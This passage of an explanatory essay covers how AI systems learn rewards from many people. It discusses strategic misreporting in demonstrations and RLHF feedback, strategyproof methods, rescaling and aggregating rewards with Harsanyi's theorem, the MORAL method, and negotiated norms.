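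The first person can exaggerate too. If nobody can demonstrate more than 20 units, he can show 20 while she shows 0, and the robot collects 10, which is what he wants. If the maximum is 12, the robot collects 6. The outcome then depends on how far each person can exaggerate. Fitting a separate reward to each person would not help, because neither demonstration shows what the person giving it wants.

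With many features, the best lie is harder to see, but Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find a good one quickly. It multiplies the features the person wants by the number of people, subtracts the total that the others demonstrate, and picks the possible demonstration whose features are closest to the result. This requires knowing what the others will demonstrate, which real people rarely know. But in the example, the second person only has to know that the average will be too high for her.

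Fickinger and colleagues tested this on a grid of 30 squares with three features. Two simulated people each gave one demonstration of 40 steps, and the robot fitted a single reward to both. The second person put weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the features. The program found that this person should demonstrate honestly when the first person cared only about the first feature, but it found a better, dishonest path when the first person cared only about the third. Whether someone demonstrates honestly can therefore depend on who else is demonstrating.

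### Gibbard's theorem

A different method of learning might seem to solve the problem. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem that limits what any method can do, and Fickinger and colleagues applied it to demonstrations. They call a method straightforward if each person has a demonstration that is best for them whatever the others do. If people can have any preferences and care only about what the robot does afterwards, every straightforward method is a lottery over two kinds of rule (leaving aside a technical condition):

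- The robot can only ever choose between two fixed trajectories.
- One person decides, by choosing from a set of trajectories or lotteries over trajectories.

Without lotteries, this leaves only methods that choose between two trajectories or always do what one particular person wants. Fickinger and colleagues consider none of the straightforward methods acceptable. That seems too harsh on the method that picks a person at random and does what they want. In the example, the robot would collect 10 units half the time and 4 units the other half. Neither person could gain by lying, and each would have the same chance of getting their way. However, the robot would never choose the compromise of 7, even if both people preferred it to the lottery.

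The theorem leaves the system's designers two options. They can restrict the preferences that people may have, or they can collect demonstrations that people care about for their own sake.

### Demonstrations that matter to the demonstrator

A commuter who takes the slower road to mislead the city has to sit in traffic. Fickinger and colleagues propose to use such costs to keep people honest. Each person then maximises

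(demonstration weight) × (own return from the demonstration) + (expected return from what the robot does).

The demonstration weight measures how much the person's time demonstrating matters compared with the robot's later behaviour. For example, it rises if the person has to demonstrate more often.

Suppose a voter values three options at 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, and two other people have voted for the second and third. If she votes for her favourite, there is a three-way tie, and a random choice is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for the second option, it wins and she gets 0.40, so she should misreport. Now suppose that each person votes by taking an option and living with it once, and that this demonstration counts as much as the final outcome (a demonstration weight of 1). Honesty is now better for her, because it gives her 0.55 + 0.33 = 0.88, while misreporting gives her 0.40 +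 0.40 = 0.80.

Fickinger and colleagues calculated how common such opportunities are with three voters and three options, when each voter's values add up to 1. If votes cost nothing, a voter could gain by misreporting for 1/3 of all possible sets of values. When people vote by demonstrating, the share falls to 1/9. (The first paper describes 1/9 as the size of the reduction, but the reduction is 2/9.)

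The second paper also claims that honesty is guaranteed under every possible method if rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M at each step and the demonstration weight is above M. However, the weight must exceed T × M, where T is the number of steps in the trajectory. A dishonest demonstration may lower a person's return by only 1, but it can change what the robot does at every step, which can be worth up to T × M.

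For instance, suppose a trajectory has 10 steps, action A is worth 1 to someone and action B is worth 0. The robot does A throughout if she demonstrates B as often as another person does, and otherwise does B throughout. The other person demonstrates B once. With a weight of 2, which is above M, honesty gives her 2 × 10 + 0 = 20, while demonstrating B once gives her 2 × 9 + 10 = 28. Honesty is best only if the weight is above 10. (This assumes that actions have certain outcomes. If rewards aren't whole numbers, T × M must be divided by the smallest difference in return between the best demonstration and any worse one.)

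This condition is demanding because, if M is 10 and trajectories have 40 steps, the demonstration has to matter more than 400 times as much as the robot's behaviour. In the second paper's grid test, the simulated person became honest when the weight rose above 100, and the people's total reward increased significantly. That threshold depends on the features' units because the program balances reward against a squared distance between features.

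Some methods can need much less. In the first paper's bandit game, people repeatedly choose between options and receive the reward from each choice. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards, then makes one choice for everybody. If it counts only each person's most frequent choice, a person has to choose dishonestly about half the time to mislead it. Suppose their favourite option is worth 0.6 and the next best 0.4. Over more than six rounds, choosing dishonestly half the time loses them more than 0.6 in reward, which is the most the robot's choice could be worth to them.

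The remedy works best when the system learns from a lot of ordinary behaviour and then makes a few decisions. It works less well when a city records a month of commuting and then sets the traffic lights for ten years, because commuters may benefit from taking a slower road for that month to influence the settings.

### What honest choices leave out

Even honest demonstrations may not show which option is best for the group. Suppose two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but if both people reliably choose their own favourite, neither ever picks it. Fickinger and colleagues prove that in such cases the robot's total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with one reliable person it can avoid any loss.

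They suggest rewarding each person for an option only the first time they choose it. Someone who prefers rewards sooner will then take their favourite first, the next best second, and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. The robot uses the rankings to choose an option. This method's distortion, the measure of worst-case welfare loss used earlier for RLHF, grows no faster than √(M log M), where M is now the number of options. The rankings still don't show how much more one person cares than another.

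### Strategic feedback to language models

People who compare a language model's responses usually face no penalty for a misleading answer. The usual method fits one model to everyone's pooled comparisons, which in effect ranks the responses by Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* pointed out that this gives people a reason to mislead. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats collecting such data as a problem of designing rules that people cannot easily manipulate.

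In the earlier three-response example, B came first although 55% of people preferred A, because everybody chose B over C. If the 55% falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 72.5% to 45% and A wins with 55%. If the other 45% respond with the same false report, C wins with 72.5%, even though everybody prefers B to C.

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that fitting each person's reward separately does not stop people from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Suppose two labellers care about two features, with weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Response A has features (0.5, 0.5) and response B has (0.75, 0). The total reward is 1 for A and 0.75 for B, so a system that adds up the rewards chooses A. If the first labeller answers as if her weights were (1, −1), the system chooses B. Her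 own reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, but the total falls from 1 to 0.75. In the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard's work to prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. Following a randomly chosen labeller achieves this fraction if no rewards are negative, because each labeller has a 1/k chance of being chosen and, when chosen, gets at least as much reward as under the policy that is best for the group. With 1,000 labellers, the worst case is at most 0.1% of the best possible average reward, but it occurs only when their interests conflict almost completely.

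Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each labeller's reward weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. Medians are hard to manipulate. If three people want 4, 7 and 10 units of a feature, the average and the median are both 7. If the first person claims to want 0, the average falls to 5.7 but the median stays at 7.

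The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently. This assumption often fails, as with the driver who can't get more river views without a longer journey. Even when it holds, labellers may gain a little by misreporting, but the possible gain shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes. The loss to the group has two parts, which scale with √(1/k) and k√(1/n), where k is the number of labellers. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many labellers, each must make a hundred times as many comparisons.

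The first part becomes small only if the median weight is close to the average. In the earlier example, where 60% of people slightly preferred A and 40% strongly preferred B, the median would favour A, although B was better on average. Using the median limits the influence of people who exaggerate how much they care, but also of people who really do care more.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining people's reported rewards are strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting. They leave out how to estimate rewards from noisy comparisons. They show that every strategyproof method is equivalent to giving each person a menu of possible system behaviours and choosing their favourite from it. A person's menu can depend on what others report, but not on what that person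 reports.

One method of this kind holds a separate majority vote on each choice between two responses. It avoids Gibbard's bad options because each vote has only two possible outcomes and, by assumption, a person's total reward is the sum of their rewards from the separate choices. If a false report changes the result of a vote, it can then only change it to the one that the person reporting likes less. Like the median, majority voting doesn't account for how strongly people feel.

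### Do people behave strategically?

There is good evidence that people adjust their behaviour when they know a system is learning from it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) asked 750 people to use a music player built for the experiment. They told some participants that its algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened to each song. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second.

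Participants also behaved differently if they expected personalised recommendations at the end, which suggests they were trying to influence those recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did this on the platforms they normally use. Some ignored songs or videos they liked because they didn't want too many similar ones later.

These people were shaping their own recommendations, so the study is stronger evidence that people teach a system than that they mislead it at other people's expense. The evidence for misleading is mostly anecdotal. Fickinger and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. The researchers suggest this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

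Even well-meant teaching can mislead an observer who doesn't account for it. A listener may skip a song they enjoy because they don't want ten more like it, but IRL would infer that they dislike the song. Cen and colleagues warn that behaviour recorded under one algorithm may not show what people would do under another. To infer what the listener wants, the observer also has to know how the listener expects the algorithm to respond to a skip.

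## Combining inferred rewards into one decision

Suppose a city has accounted for misleading behaviour and has good estimates of what its commuters want. It still has to set the traffic lights where Ann's road meets Bo's. Giving Ann's road priority is worth 10 to her and 1 to Bo. Giving Bo's road priority is worth 1 to her and 9 to him. An even split is worth 4 to each. These estimates alone don't give the city a single objective to maximise.

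Fickinger and colleagues give two examples of social welfare functions that could combine the rewards, the sum and the minimum. Ann's road has the highest sum, 11, compared with 10 for Bo's road and 8 for the even split. The even split has the highest minimum, because the worse-off person gets 4 instead of 1. Observing Ann and Bo for longer would not show which function to use, because that is a moral question.

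### The scale of each person's reward

Both rules assume that Ann's and Bo's rewards are on the same scale. Suppose Ann gains 1 from option X, Bo gains 0.6 from option Y, and neither gains anything from the other option. X then has the larger sum. The city inferred these gains from how often each person chose their favourite (73% for Ann and 65% for Bo), assuming a β of 1 for both. If Bo's β is really 0.5, his choices imply a gain of 1.2 from Y, and Y has the larger sum.

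Assuming the same β (choice consistency) for everyone gives more weight to people who choose more consistently. In talk slides hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Russell lists "utility monsters" among the problems of serving many people. These are imaginary people who gain so much from everything that adding up everyone's gains would always favour them. A very consistent chooser can look like one, because if their β is 100 and the observer assumes 1, their gains appear 100 times too large.

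Behaviour alone doesn't determine the scale of a person's reward or the constant added to it. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) consider this a major shortcoming of adding different people's rewards together.

The constant doesn't affect which option has the highest sum, but it can affect which has the highest minimum. If the city adds 5 to all of Ann's rewards, her road still has the highest sum, but the option with the highest minimum changes from the even split to Bo's road. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi explains that using the sum requires comparing differences in people's utility, while using the minimum requires comparing levels. He also shows that if levels of cardinal utility are comparable, differences are too. If Ann and Bo are equally well off in each of two situations, moving from one to the other changes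 their utilities by the same amount.

### Putting people on a common scale

One response is to rescale everyone's rewards by the same rule before adding them. The rule could give everyone the same range, the same variance or the same total. The table shows each rule applied to the rewards for five traffic plans, with each person's reward for their worst plan set to zero.

| Plan | Value to Ann | Value to Bo | Sum with equal ranges | Sum with equal variances | Sum with equal totals |
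|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.55 | **0.57** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.10 | **2.65** | 0.54 |
| C | 0.15 | 1 | **1.15** | 2.62 | 0.49 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.40 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules select different plans because they rest on different assumptions about people. Using equal ranges means assuming that the difference between the best and worst plans matters equally to everyone, and using equal variances means assuming the same of a typical difference between plans. Equal totals, which Fickinger and colleagues assume in their bandit game, give less weight per plan to someone who likes many plans. Bo likes more of the plans than Ann does, so under this rule his favourite counts for 0.4 and hers for 0.57.

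Behaviour provides no evidence for any of these assumptions. The results also depend on which plans are on the list. Adding a plan worth −1 to Ann would double her range and so halve the weight of all her other preferences, even if nobody would ever choose that plan. With only two options, all three rules reduce to a majority vote, because each person gives their favourite the same score however much they care. Ann's X and Bo's Y would therefore tie.

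When decisions have later consequences, Alamdari and colleagues rescale each person's returns so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1. They leave out anyone who is indifferent between all policies. But someone who is almost indifferent gets the same weight as someone who cares a great deal.

If rewards are weighted sums of features, a designer can normalise the weights instead. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses two versions, one where the weights add up to 1 and one where the weight vector has length 1. Either works for one person, but the choice matters when the system adds several people's rewards. Someone who cares about only one feature gives it a weight of 1 in both versions. Someone who cares equally about two features gives each 0.5 in the first version and 0.71 in the second, which gives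 them 41% more influence.

Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends comparisons between people using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice, as the unit for everyone. This gives some support for assuming a common β. When β is 1, someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time if the gap between them is one unit, and psychologists often define a just noticeable difference in a similar way. But the argument works only if people choose inconsistently because they can barely feel the difference. If Bo is tired or distracted, his inconsistency is a poor guide to how much he would enjoy Y.

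People compare each other's gains in everyday life. Harsanyi's example is deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he recommends imagining oneself in each person's position with that person's attitudes, and expects different judges to usually reach similar conclusions. He accepts that some cases are much harder, such as judging how much others enjoy a form of abstract art that we don't enjoy ourselves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concedes that adding people's utilities has no rigorous basis, but warns that a powerful AI system that could not combine people's values would make one person a dictator.

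### Using rankings instead

A system can also combine people's rankings, instead of adding their utilities or making one person a dictator. Alamdari and colleagues score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. They calculate this share as a volume in a space that describes each policy by how often it leads to each state and action. Rescaling someone's reward doesn't change their scores.

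A system can then apply voting rules to these scores. It could add them up, which gives a version of the Borda count. It could also choose a policy that no group can block. Under this rule, 60% of people can block a policy if they all prefer the same 40% or more of the alternatives. In Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, a rule called quantile fairness looked especially appealing. It maximizes the score a policy gets from the person who ranks it lowest.

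Using rankings avoids the need to compare how much people care, but it makes the decision depend on how the designer describes the options. Suppose Ann wants X, Bo wants Y, and a policy sets the probability of each. Quantile fairness chooses X half the time. If the designer lists Y as two identical actions, more of the possible policies make Y likelier than X, and the rule chooses X only 29% of the time, even though Ann's and Bo's preferences are the same as before.

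### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three assumptions:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries follows expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of lotteries does too.
- If a lottery is at least as good for everyone as another, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

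The overall ranking must then be equivalent to a weighted sum of individual utilities.

In the traffic light example, maximising the minimum reward conflicts with these assumptions. If a coin toss decides whether Ann's or Bo's road gets priority, Ann's expected reward is 5.5 and Bo's is 5, so both prefer the toss to the even split. But whichever road gets priority, one person gets only 1, so a planner who maximises the expected minimum would choose the even split against both people's wishes. A planner who instead maximises the minimum of the two expected rewards would prefer the coin toss to either of its possible outcomes, which expected utility theory does not allow.

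Some critics think such a preference can be reasonable. If the city has one parking permit, tossing a coin for it may be fairer than giving it to Ann, even if the expected total is the same. Greaves cites Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen among those who question whether the overall ranking should follow expected utility theory.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should imagine having the same chance of being anyone. But equal weights have no definite meaning until people's utilities are on a common scale, because doubling Bo's reward and halving his weight leads to the same decision.

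People must also agree about probabilities. When they don't, the weights shift towards people whose predictions prove correct, according to work with Andrew Critch and Nishant Desai that Russell cites in his slides. Suppose Ann thinks a jam tomorrow is 80% likely and Bo thinks it is 20% likely. Both could welcome a plan that favours Ann if there is a jam and Bo if there isn't, because each expects to benefit. If they started with equal weights, Ann would have four times Bo's weight after a jam.

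Another dispute is whether the sum in the theorem measures well-being. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, describes Sen as objecting that utilities derived from choices between lotteries are only ordinal, while utilitarianism needs cardinal ones. Suppose three outcomes give Ann well-being of 0, 1 and 4, but she dislikes risk and chooses between lotteries as if they were worth 0, 1 and 2. Harsanyi's sum would count her move from the first outcome to the second as equal to her move from the second to the third, although the latter adds three times as much to her well-being.

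Greaves replies that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity, so there may be no independent numbers like 0, 1 and 4 that Harsanyi missed. On this view, Harsanyi gave a vague idea a definite meaning and then showed that utilitarianism follows, given his assumptions. Greaves thinks much of the dispute is about words. However, this defence is about how to measure one person's well-being, so it doesn't provide the exchange rate between Ann and Bo.

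Aouad and colleagues use axioms like the theorem's to justify adding users' utilities in RLHF, but they note that their utilities describe outcomes that are certain, while the theorem is about lotteries. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) relates its simplest method, adding reward functions, to the theorem, on the condition that the utility functions are correctly specified, which inferred rewards often are not. The theorem is a good argument for a weighted sum if one accepts its assumptions, but it doesn't fix a bad estimate or determine the weights.

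### Whether concern for others should count

A designer must also decide whether to add people's intrinsic rewards or their effective rewards, which include their concern for others. Suppose Ann has two friends who each put a weight of 0.5 on her intrinsic reward, and nobody else cares about Bo. A benefit worth 1 to Ann raises the total effective reward by 2, while one worth 1.5 to Bo raises it by only 1.5. Adding effective rewards would therefore favour Ann because she has friends, even though Bo would gain more.

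Malice has the opposite effect. If two neighbours each put a weight of −1 on Bo's intrinsic reward, every unit he gains lowers the total by 1, so a system that maximised the total would try to make him worse off.

Harsanyi excluded malice because he thought our moral obligations to each other rest on goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt somebody else out of spite. He still counted a malicious person as a member of the moral community, but left their malice out of social utility. His *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* excludes all "external preferences" from social utility, including kind as well as hostile wishes for others. Ng likewise argues that social evaluation should count a person's concern for others' welfare only as far as it affects that person's own welfare.

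Russell makes a narrower proposal in the Future of Life Institute slides. He notes that people can be "nasty" and suggests that AI systems "zero out negative-altruism preferences", including sadism, pride and envy. In the model of altruism used earlier, this means replacing every negative λ with 0. Bo's neighbours would then no longer count against him, but Ann would keep the advantage of having friends.

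Some utilitarians, such as the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, have argued that a sadist's pleasure is not bad in itself, and that sadism is wrong because of its effects. The victim's suffering would usually outweigh the pleasure. But if 1,000 people each gained 0.01 from watching someone lose 5, their total gain of 10 would exceed the loss. Leaving malicious pleasure out of the total avoids this result.

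Excluding all concern for others from the combined reward can favour an option that everyone likes less. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 2 on her son's reward. One option gives her an intrinsic reward of 2 and him nothing, and the other gives him 1.5 and her nothing. Ann and her son both prefer the second, which Ann values at 2 × 1.5 = 3, against 2 for the first. But the sum of their intrinsic rewards is higher for the first. This conflicts with the unanimity assumption in Harsanyi's theorem, unless that assumption applies only to what people want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem applies most naturally to such self-regarding preferences.

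A negative λ may not indicate malice. People may reject an uneven offer in an ultimatum game out of envy or to protest unfair treatment, and a system that set every negative λ to 0 would ignore both motives. The estimates can also be wrong. If IRL wrongly attributes a hostile chef's blocking of the pot to a liking for that spot, setting negative λs to 0 will not remove the hostility.

### MORAL

A system can learn the weights from a user's preferences instead of fixing them in advance. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) first uses adversarial IRL to learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations. The system then shows a user pairs of trajectories, and the user picks the better one in each pair. It assumes that the user follows the logit choice rule, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the experts' rewards, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each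 set of weights. It then trains a policy on the average weights and draws the next pairs from that policy's behaviour, choosing pairs whose answers should rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

MORAL also rescales each expert's learned reward so that that expert's behaviour has a return of size 1. The user's answers can correct for this normalisation. If an expert's reward is too large, the user will tend to prefer trajectories that imply a smaller weight on it.

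The first experiment used a simulated 6 by 6 grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. The agent received a hand-written reward for using the extinguisher, and 50 simulated demonstrations showed an expert rescuing people. The simulated user always preferred to save more people and used firefighting only to break ties. After ten questions, MORAL consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire than after 25. The researchers compared the final policy with one from a method that learned a single reward from comparisons alone.

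| | People saved, out of 6 | Firefighting score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.1 | 25 |
| Comparisons alone | 5.62 | 12.3 | 1,000 |

MORAL had a large advantage because it started with the demonstrations and the firefighting reward. The extra 975 questions were meant to compensate for this. The experiment also had only one expert, so it did not involve a conflict between experts.

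In the second experiment, an agent on a 16 by 16 grid had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles. One simulated expert helped people and another cleaned, and both avoided breaking vases. A hand-written reward covered deliveries. The simulated user wanted a particular ratio of the three tasks, such as 3:1:1, which varied between runs. After 25 questions to the user, most of the learned policies came very close to the requested ratio. The agent broke more vases when the user put more weight on deliveries, because the delivery reward included no penalty for breaking them.

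Peschl and colleagues then removed the delivery reward and had the user prefer trajectories with more broken vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so a user can't reverse something that all the experts agree on. This is a useful safeguard, but it fails if any of the experts' rewards encourages unsafe behaviour.

MORAL's error rose sharply when 10% of the user's answers were random, but even with 30% random answers it did slightly better than a version that asked random questions and got perfect answers. The researchers tested it only on simulated experts and users.

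The method leaves the comparison between people to the user, who in effect decides how much each expert matters. Peschl and colleagues say that technical methods can't settle which values a system should have. Weighted sums also rule out some compromises. In the traffic example, no set of weights makes the even split the best setting, because one of the two roads always scores higher than the split. A user who cared most about the worst-off person could not express that through the weights.

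### Norms instead of aggregated preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms that the people affected have negotiated, rather than maximise people's combined preferences. These norms should differ by role. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in part that the preferences a system collects are often not the ones that matter. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up their answers may measure their enjoyment, but not whether the model should write the stories. The researchers suggest that copyright holders could have a veto. When judging harmful language, developers might give more weight to the people it affects most, who may also know more about the harm.

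They also doubt that everyone's preferences fit on one scale. A person may be unable to compare two careers, and comparing gains between people is harder still. They do not claim that such comparisons are always impossible. If one person's refusal to wear a mask would make another seriously ill, the illness should count for more than the inconvenience of the mask. But they think this judgement needs a moral justification that utility theory can't provide.

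Other objections are practical. Finding the best outcome for all of humanity would require enormous amounts of information and computation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare the task to central economic planning. They also argue that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that building one would concentrate a dangerous amount of power. Norms require less altruism from developers, because even self-interested parties can benefit from rules that limit the harm they do to each other.

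People may disagree about norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow norms people would agree to, even if they never actually negotiate. When a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can use its own norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree more easily on a few principles than on a ranking of every possible outcome. They concede that disagreement is more dangerous when systems do serious harm to others, but hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

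These answers are persuasive for personal assistants, where people with different values can use different systems, but weaker for shared decisions. To predict what people would agree to, a system would still have to infer what they want and how strongly they want it, and perhaps compare their preferences. Negotiated norms can also reflect bargaining power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want agreements to be fair. Under some theories, an agreement is fair if nobody could reasonably reject it, but people can disagree about what is reasonable.

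Norms can also leave a decision open. The city might agree that no driver should wait more than two minutes at a red light. This would rule out the most extreme settings, but Ann and Bo would still disagree about which of the remaining settings to use, and the city has to choose one for both of them.
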